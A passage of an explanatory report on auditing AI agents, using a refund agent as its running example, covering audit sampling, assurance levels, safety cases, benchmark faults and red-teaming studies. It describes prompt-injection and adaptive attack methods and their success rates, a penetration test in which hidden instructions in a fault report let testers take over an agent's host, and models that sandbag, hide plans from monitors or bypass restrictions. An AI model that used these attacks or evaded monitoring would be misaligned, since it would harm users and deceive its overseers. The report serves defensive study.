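The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every failure she sees. With refund approvals, she may not be able to tell from the log whether an employee read the order record or just clicked the button. If 5 per cent of approvals are failures and she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 25 falls from 72 to 47 per cent. The cases also have to come from the whole period. If the vendor supplies records only from February, a quiet month, the result applies only to February.

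Sampling works worst for failures that are rare and severe. Suppose an engineer switched off the daily ceiling on refunds for one hour in March to clear a backlog. A fraudster who noticed could have emptied the refund account in that time. The six months contain 4,344 hours, so a random sample of 25 hours would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of including that one.

The auditor can find this failure in minutes by searching the settings log for every change to the ceiling. Where records are in a standard form, a short program can check all of them, for example by comparing every refund of the past six months with the order price and the warehouse scan. Where a person has to judge each case, the auditor can pick suspicious ones, such as the largest refunds or approvals that took under two seconds. She will probably find more faults that way, but she can't use them to estimate how often the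 control fails overall.

Auditors can't find some weaknesses by searching logs, because nobody has tried to exploit them yet. If nobody has sent the agent a particular trick email, auditors can't tell from even a complete check of the log that the trick works, so someone has to attack the agent to find out.

### Judging the whole by one part

The auditor can draw a perfect sample and still mislead the shop if she sampled the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error", which covers this mistake. They describe four ways it happens at companies that train leading models, all of which could happen at the refund vendor too.

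- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the best-known system and overlooks a riskier one. The vendor might run a second agent for wholesale customers, with a much higher refund limit and no approval step.
- Configuration drift: the model stays the same, but someone changes its instructions, filters or tools after the audit, or the test copy never matched the live one.
- Safe parts in an unsafe assembly: one model reads emails but cannot pay, and another decides on refunds but never sees emails. Each passes its own test. But the order record includes a gift message that the customer typed, and the deciding model reads the order record.
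- Boundary mismatch: the vendor guards its public email address well but leaves the payment password in a code store that every contractor can open.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study models and the software around them, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions together. They point out that at least two leading AI developers have lost research secrets to theft, and that a review of those companies' public products would not have covered the weakness. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computers may be training a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Interviews about decisions help the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, since they show who wrote them and what those people stood to gain.

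A company-wide audit of a vendor costs far more than a narrow one, and a shop that uses the vendor's refund tool may not need it. If the shop only wants to know whether the tool follows its rules, an examination of that tool can tell it, but the result doesn't justify vouching for the vendor as a whole.

### Four levels for leading AI developers

The refund agent runs on a rented model, whose developer is much harder to audit than the vendor because it has more systems, more secrets, and possibly stronger reasons to hide a problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that people who rely on such an audit know how thorough it was. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

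| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several versions of one system from outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
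| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full view of all models; any process, person or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
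| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and short-notice inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of external testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other fields would not call this an audit, but they count it as one because it is better than the company's word alone.

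At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She reruns a sample of the company's tests, as the accountant did with the March release, and checks logs to see whether past decisions followed the rules. She also checks that the model she tested is the one customers use, partly by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' output, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than it could. She still assumes that the records she samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving her.

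That assumption weakens at AAL-3 and disappears at AAL-4. An AAL-3 auditor follows large training runs as they happen, and someone other than the company pays her. The audit still depends on the monitoring equipment and on at least one honest, competent auditor. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from arms control. Several teams that share no tools or staff check the same facts, technicians destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computers. Governments might want this level if the United States and China agreed on limits but neither trusted the other to keep them.

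In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-1 already achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. A company that advertises AAL-3 today should therefore have to explain how its auditors solved problems that this group considered unsolved.

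Leading developers are the likely buyers of these audits. A cost of a million dollars is small beside their budgets but far too much for most companies that build products such as the refund agent. Those companies will mostly have to rely on audits that the developers have paid for.

### Internal audit and continuous monitoring

Outside audits happen at intervals, and a lot can go wrong between them. Many large companies therefore have an internal audit department, whose staff examine other departments and report to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work they check. An internal audit is still a first-party check, but the staff can normally see more than an outsider can.

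*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts internal audits at leading AI developers by what the staff examine. Audits of models deal most directly with dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new methods. Audits of surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid longer, and ordinary security auditors can do much of the work. Audits of governance, such as who may stop a release, are the cheapest and stay valid the longest, but they reveal the least about what a model can do.

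Leading developers already commission outside tests of models and hold security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues find little evidence that anyone checks whether a developer's management follows the company's own safety framework. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should assign responsibility for such checks at board level, but they can choose who does them. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company hire outside specialists and decide how much secret material each of them sees.

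Yearly audits are too infrequent for some of this work. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major model release about every 110 days, so three new models might appear between two annual audits. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing to the speed of change, with periodic reviews for management and safety culture, an extra review after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for settings and live behaviour.

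At the refund vendor, a program could compare the list of live versions with the test records every morning. It would have flagged each May release within a day. The accountant found them weeks later, and only because her sample happened to include one. Because the program would check every release, the auditor would not need the sampling formula for that control, but would have to examine the program itself, including who can switch it off.

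### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

By the end of an audit, the shop may have a clean opinion, a few exceptions, thousands of test results and a proof about the refund tool. An assurance case sets out how this evidence supports a claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the safety version, in which the claim is that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a particular context, so a case for an agent that issues refunds would not cover the same agent once it approves loans.

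A case for the vendor's security claim, that no email can make the agent pay a forbidden refund, might need four supporting claims:

1. The refund tool refuses every automatic refund outside the policy. Evidence: the mathematical proof about its code, and the accountant's attempts to claim twice.
2. Every automatic refund goes through that tool. Evidence: an inspection of who and what can use the payment account, and a comparison of all payments with the tool's log.
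3. Staff who approve exceptions check the order record. Evidence: an afternoon of observation, with mixed results.
4. The live version of the agent and its tool is the one that passed the tests. Evidence: the release records, with two exceptions.

Laying out the argument this way shows that it does not depend on the model resisting trick emails, because the tool blocks forbidden refunds whatever the model outputs. It also shows that the third claim is the weakest, and that the vendor would gain more by changing the approval screen than by running another 10,000 test emails. All four claims must also be true for the argument to hold. If the shop were 95 per cent confident in each, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 81 per cent confident in all four (0.95⁴).

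OpenAI has proposed such arguments for training its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in training bypassed the company's internet restrictions. The proposal would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

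The technical part of the proposal covers alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track whether it recognises that it is being tested, with limits beyond which a run may not proceed. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans from the monitors. The run should pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家.

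These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by employees or customers. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

By December, OpenAI wanted all leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce this. To set the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its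 internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and until they can, an auditor could hardly use perplexity as a criterion.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The engineers who write the case want permission to proceed, and their task is to show that the system is safe, so they collect reasons why it is and stop when the argument looks complete. One example is the British Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the key dangers.

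Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias exists with or without a written argument, and that critics can attack an argument more easily once it is on paper. They suggest giving someone the job of attacking it. OpenAI's proposed guidelines partly follow this approach. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists dissents among the requirements, in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people suppose that the run has already gone wrong and explain why. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each case, and IT之家 reports that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

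The vetoes only partly answer the objection, because all these people work for the company that wants the model. A manager whose performance review depends on the case has a reason to make it look complete, as well as to ensure that it is sound. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He worries about arguments that list known risks, since a list cannot cover a danger that nobody thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it.

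Review by a critic from outside the company would be a stronger test. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to show safety case documents to Transluce, one of four outside groups with temporary access to its systems. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

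## How do testers attack and stress the system itself?

Testers attack or overload the system itself to find weaknesses that the vendor's records don't show. They may work on a copy of the agent with made-up orders, on the vendor's whole computer system, or on the live agent while it serves customers. More realistic tests usually cost more and can do more damage, so it makes sense to start with the cheaper ones. The table begins with the least realistic tests.

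| Test | What the tester starts with | What the tester does | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | A list of tasks or attacks, with an answer key | Runs the agent on each one and scores it | A success rate | Anything not on the list |
| Automated attack search | A copy of the agent and a program that writes attacks | Lets the program revise its attacks after each attempt | Attacks that worked, and how often | Tricks the program would never try |
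| Expert red teaming | Skilled people and a goal | Attacks, reads the replies and changes tactics | Working attacks, often with an explanation | Whatever these people did not think of |
| Penetration test | Permission, an agreed scope and perhaps the source code | Looks for a way in through software, accounts and networks | A list of flaws with proof | Systems outside the scope; flaws that take longer to find |
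| Load and fault-injection test | A copy of the system, artificial traffic and a list of faults | Raises the traffic and breaks parts on purpose | The point at which the service fails, and how it recovers | Faults nobody listed; suppliers' limits |
| Trial in live use | The real agent, with limited powers | Lets customers or invited attackers use it | Behaviour under real conditions | Rare events; attackers who stay away |

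### Fixed benchmarks and their faults

A benchmark for the refund agent might add 200 known trick emails to the vendor's regression tests. The shop could also run the benchmark on a rival product and compare the scores. The comparison depends on an accurate answer key, and in 2026 OpenAI found serious mistakes in two widely used programming benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets the code and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious faults. Some hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected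 correct repairs. The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. But the roughly 82 faulty problems alone are about 16 per cent of the 500.

Other faults made scores too high. The problems and their solutions are public, so models can learn them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each reproduced details of some problems or repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

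OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of every task, found 15 to 24 per cent unsolvable. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

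The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and 70 per cent are sound, at least ten percentage points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests too weak to detect an incomplete repair. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

The refund vendor can avoid some of these problems by writing its own test cases, keeping them private and having two people agree on the correct decision for each. It should also check a sample of passes by hand, because people naturally investigate failures and may miss the undeserved passes that a weak test produces.

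Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking this, but that recommendation doesn't show how large the problem is.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the vendor sends the agent 300 test emails and it handles every one correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have passed by chance. By the accountant's sampling formula, an agent that fails independently with probability p on each email has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n emails in a row correctly. Here n is 300 and p is unknown.

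To find an upper bound, statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run became a one-in-20 stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The vendor can therefore claim "below 1 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. To claim "below 0.1 per cent", it needs 3,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

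A bound of 1 per cent matches the accuracy part of the vendor's reliability claim, as long as the 300 emails are a random sample of what customers send. It gives much less support to the security claim. An attacker who has a 1 per cent chance on each try, and makes 100 independent tries, succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The failure rate on each try has to be about 0.05 per cent to keep that attacker's chance of success below 5 per cent. The vendor would need nearly 6,000 trials without a failure to support that rate.

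Both calculations assume that the odds are the same on every try, but measurements on real models differ from this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks got past that model 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. Fixed odds of 4.7 per cent would have given 38 per cent within ten attempts and 99 per cent within 100. The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones but achieve little in the rest.

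*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) shows that newer models resist these attacks better. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If every attempt had that same chance, the success rate within 15 attempts would have been 38 per cent.

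Adaptive attackers, who change their method in response to what they see, cause an error in the other direction. A fraudster learns from each refusal, so his fiftieth email may be far better than his first. Once one works, he sends it repeatedly, and his chance of success on each try may jump from almost zero to more than half. The 300 clean trials are still good evidence about similar emails, but they put no limit on the success rate of an email that someone designs next month to beat this agent.

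### Automated attack search

Testers can use a program to imitate an adaptive attacker. The program writes a trick email, shows it to a copy of the agent, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. It may repeat this loop thousands of times. The tester then has the attacks that worked and knows roughly how much effort they took.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against users who try to get harmful information out of a model. For each one, the researchers chose whichever method they thought most likely to work. The automated methods were:

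- calculating which small changes of wording would most affect the model's output;
- training a second model by trial and reward to write attacks;
- an evolutionary search, which keeps the best attacks and has a language model vary them.

Attack success rates rose above 90 per cent against most of the defences. Two defences that help a model tell its instructions apart from outside text had let through as little as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the search got past both more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The search got past one detector 76 per cent of the time with no information about it, and 95 per cent of the time with its full description.

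Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be beaten at all. A fraudster who wants £400 may not make that effort. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker with fewer resources. This attacker was a program that received only the injection success rate, had a small number of attempts, and was not told which defence it faced. It attacked ten defences on five models.

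One of the ten, a filter called PIGuard, appears in both experiments. It stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but 28.0 per cent of attacks succeeded after Ma and colleagues' program adapted them. Nasr's search, which used the filter's confidence scores, reached a success rate of 71 per cent against the same filter. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so access to those scores may not explain the whole gap. Still, a claim such as "our filter stops 99 per cent of attacks" needs a description of the attacker, including what they could see and how many times they could try.

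Ma and colleagues also found defences that remained effective. Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make, kept attack success low even when attackers adapted to it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences meant to protect secrets, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets, and code can look for a known secret more easily than for a customer's address in an unexpected form.

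Attacks in Ma's tests also worked much more often when the user's request made the action depend on the content, as in "deal with this email", than when it named the action. If the refund vendor's staff give vague instructions like this, the vendor should include them in its tests.

Some adaptive searches produce less dramatic figures. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), average attack success against a set of defences rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that do well on one benchmark often fail on others. A vendor that reports a single benchmark may have picked the one that suits its product.

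A search for attacks that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) ran an existing attack program against its own defended model, but the program got no useful feedback and so could not improve its attacks. The paper does not count this failure as evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks. A reviewer can check for this problem by running the same search on an undefended copy of the agent. If it fails there too, the search was too weak to test the defence.

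### Expert red teaming

In the same study, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks succeeded in none, the automated search in 69 per cent, and the people, between them, in all. This shows that people can find serious weaknesses where an automated search has found none. It doesn't show that a typical human tester beats the program, because it compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd.

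Competitions of this kind have become the largest source of evidence on how well agents resist human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran between 8 March and 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break stated rules. The agents were built on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping or handling medical records. An automated judge scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

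The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for those typed straight into the conversation.

The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. The models broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules with one attempt per rule, and most broke nearly all of them with ten. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures show what someone with a good collection of attacks can do, and a beginner would do worse.

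*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which all the attacks were hidden in outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

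These rates are lower than in 2025, but the new rule about hiding the attack made success harder, so the two competitions alone don't show how much the models improved. Other conditions made the attacks easier. Attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real fraudster would have to find out.

Dziemian and colleagues give several reasons to be careful with a red team's results. A few skilled participants disproportionately affected the results. Each of the four most widely useful attack templates came from a single participant, so the organisers might never have seen it if that person hadn't taken part. Effective methods also spread, and on several models successes came faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a strategy that worked. A short test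 could have ended before that point.

Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same models, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The refund vendor should therefore run each successful trick email perhaps 20 times, both before and after a repair, and report how often it works.

Test results depend heavily on which model the attacks were collected from. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests an agent built on a strong model with attacks that beat a weak one may get a perfect score and learn very little. NIST considers competitions particularly useful for models that already resist the known, fixed attacks, because competitions provide new ones.

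### Penetration tests

A penetration tester looks for the easiest way to reach the refund account, even if it doesn't involve the language model. She first agrees with the vendor on which machines she may touch and what she must not do, such as delete data. She then maps the network, tries weak passwords and known flaws, and uses one foothold to reach the next. In her report, she lists each flaw, proves that it is real and suggests a repair.

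The results of a penetration test depend heavily on who performs it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a large research university's computer science networks, which connected about 8,000 machines. Everyone had the same instructions, the same type of computer and a student's level of access, and worked for up to ten hours.

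Together, the ten testers found 49 different real flaws, with individual totals ranging from three to 13. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others were found by only one or two testers each. Even the testers who found the most missed about three-quarters of the group's total, and the average tester found about one flaw in seven. Because so many flaws turned up only once, all ten testers probably missed others.

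Every participant found at least one critical flaw, so any of them could have told the university that it had a serious problem, but none could have given it a nearly complete list. A vendor that hires one tester, fixes the seven flaws in her report and announces that it has "passed a penetration test" may still have dozens of flaws.

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same network. Their own system, ARTEMIS, divides the work among several agents. It came second overall under a scoring scheme that rewarded difficult and serious findings, and nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. A cheaper version also reported 11 flaws, but only six were real. It cost about $18 an hour, compared with the researchers' figure of about $60 for a professional. Both versions used models from 2025, and later models may do better.

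People and programs missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals used a graphical remote-control page to take over Windows machines. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical pages and missed this flaw, although it found it when the researchers gave it hints. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose web page would not open in modern browsers, and which every human had given up on. A vendor that can afford both human testers and AI agents would do well to use both. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a security competition in which a team of people working with AI got further on the hardest of three challenges than any team made up only of AI agents.

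An AI tester's findings vary from run to run, so Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose running each AI tester several times and scoring the combined findings as well as the separate runs. The university experiment included only ten people and one run of each AI system, too few for firm conclusions about who is better. It was also shorter than a typical professional test, which lasts one to two weeks, and the university's staff knew about it and allowed some actions they would normally have blocked.

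Those targets were not AI products, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of commercial agents by a team at IBM Research. For the first test, the developers supplied the source code, a diagram of the system and a separate copy to attack. The agent read reports of software faults and proposed repairs. The testers hid instructions in a fault report, using text that the agent could read but people could not see on the page. The agent could run only commands from an approved list, but some of them could start other programs. The testers used those commands to take control of the computer that hosted the agent, and from there reached stored copies of other customers' code.

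The second product let users build their own agents. It ran their code with few restrictions, on computers that could connect freely to the internet and that kept data from one user's session to the next.

Eykholt and colleagues then asked the developers what they had relied on for protection. One team had treated a user's request for a review as consent to anything the agent did, although the user could not see the hidden instructions. The team had also trusted the list of approved commands and a hosting environment that had been safe enough for ordinary software. These could pass as user approval, restricted commands and secure hosting, but an auditor who only confirmed that each control existed would have missed the attack path through all three.

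### Load and fault-injection tests

Heavy traffic can break the vendor's ten-minute promise even without an attacker. In a load test, a program sends artificial emails to a copy of the system, first at the normal rate and then faster, until replies become late or wrong. The tester records how many requests the system can handle and how long the slowest replies take. The average reply time is a poor guide. If 95 replies in 100 take one minute and the other five take half an hour, the average is under two and a half minutes, but the vendor has broken its promise to five customers.

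A load test also has to last long enough for delays to build up. Suppose the agent can settle 20 emails a minute and 30 arrive, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After five minutes, a new email waits only two and a half minutes, and the system would appear to cope if the test ended there. After 20 minutes, the queue holds 200 emails, and every new one waits ten minutes or more.

In a fault-injection test, engineers break parts of the system on purpose. They slow down the order database, cut the connection to the rented model, or let the payment system issue a refund and then lose the confirmation. They watch whether the agent queues the request, guesses, or pays twice, and how long the service takes to recover. These tests are best run first on a copy of the system. Some companies later run them on the live system, on a small scale and with a way to stop, because a copy rarely matches the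 live system exactly.

The number of possible fault combinations limits what these tests can cover. A system with 12 parts has 12 single faults but 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and serious outages often involve more than one fault. Engineers can test the likely pairs, such as a slow database during the holiday rush, but they can't do much about a supplier's limits. The vendor may show in October that its own software handles five times the usual traffic, then find in December that the model's developer has slowed service for all its customers because they are all busy at once.

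The vendor should also send its trick emails during the load test. If the software switches to a weaker fallback model when the main one is overloaded, a fraudster could flood the service to get the weaker model to read his email. A security team that tests only under light load would miss this, as would a reliability team that sends only honest requests.

### Trials in live use

The agent eventually has to handle requests from real customers, who write emails that no tester would invent. A staged release shows how well it does this, but slowly. At the 5 per cent stage, with 15 requests a day, the vendor needs 20 days without a wrong decision before it can claim an error rate below 1 per cent. Someone also has to check each decision, because the correct answers to live requests aren't known in advance.

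Ordinary customers rarely attack an agent, so a month without a breach is little evidence that it is secure. Some developers therefore invite attacks. Willison (2026) describes a challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who asked the public to email his AI assistant and make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions against such attacks. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret.

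By the 3/n rule, 6,000 clean trials would put the success rate below 0.05 per cent, about the level needed to hold off a fraudster with 100 tries. But the rule works only if the attempts are independent and drawn from the same population as future attacks. Many of the 2,000 probably tried the same well-known tricks, and someone with a valuable new method has good reason to save it for a target that holds money. Willison is impressed by the progress in training models to resist such attacks but still would not use an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

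The challenge did cause one failure, though not the kind it was looking for. So many emails arrived that Google suspended the assistant's account.

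## Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

The accountant has given the refund vendor a clean opinion, and the shop would like to know how much safer that makes it. Certifiers and governments publish impressive figures on how rarely certified organisations suffer breaches or claim on their insurance. Those figures usually run together three questions:

- whether security controls, such as two-factor login, reduce incidents;
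- whether a certificate shows that a company has those controls;
- whether the audit achieves anything beyond the controls.

Researchers have some good evidence on controls, less on certificates and almost none on audits.

### Do controls reduce incidents?

Companies with more security controls tend to report more attacks, a pattern Gandal, Moore and colleagues found among Israeli companies in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. This doesn't mean that controls attract attackers. Companies often buy security after an attack, and large, rich companies both attract more attackers and can afford more controls.

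Israel's statistics bureau ran the survey in 2020 and 2021 for the national cyber agency. Companies were required to answer, and 81 per cent of the 2,500 surveyed did. Each company marked which of 20 controls it used and reported whether it had handled a cyber attack in the previous 12 months. Gandal and colleagues studied the 993 companies that knew about security directives the agency had issued in June 2017. These companies used 15 controls on average, and 46 per cent had handled an attack. Among companies of similar size, industry and internet use, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of having handled an attack.

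To separate cause from effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences how many controls a company has but affects attacks in no other way. They chose whether a company had fully implemented the 2017 directives, as 384 of the 993 reported. The attacks in the survey happened in 2019 or later, so companies that followed the directives had probably installed the controls first. The calculation has three steps:

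1. Companies that had fully implemented the directives used 1.24 more controls than otherwise similar companies.
2. They were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have handled an attack, a difference implied by the published estimates.
3. If the extra controls explain the whole difference, each control lowers the chance of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 1.24, or about 4.7 points.

The riskiest companies in the survey were large, had high revenues, sold online and used cloud services. For them, using 18 controls instead of 13 lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 81 to 58 per cent. Gandal and colleagues also looked at six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. Adopting all six lowers the estimate for the riskiest companies from 80 to 42 per cent.

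Both results are calculated from the same 5.8 points, so neither confirms the other. The first divides the 5.8 points by the number of extra controls, and the second divides them by the difference in how many companies had all six basic controls. Companies with all six used 18 controls on average, against 13 for the rest, so the other controls may explain part of the second result.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the six basic controls runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.09, above the conventional 0.05 threshold, although a one-sided test gives a value below it.

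The survey counted attempted attacks that staff had to deal with, so 42 per cent is not the chance of a breach. Only about a tenth of the companies that had handled an attack reported any harm. Companies also described their own controls, so one that used two-factor login on a single system might have reported having that control.

The most serious doubt concerns the instrument. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects attacks only through the controls a company adopts. But a vigilant company may also have managers who question an odd invoice, a habit that would not appear in a list of controls. In that case, the estimate of 4.7 points per control is too high. The estimate could also be too low, either because vigilant companies notice attacks that careless ones miss or because, as Gandal and colleagues suggest, some companies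 probably implemented the directives in response to an attack.

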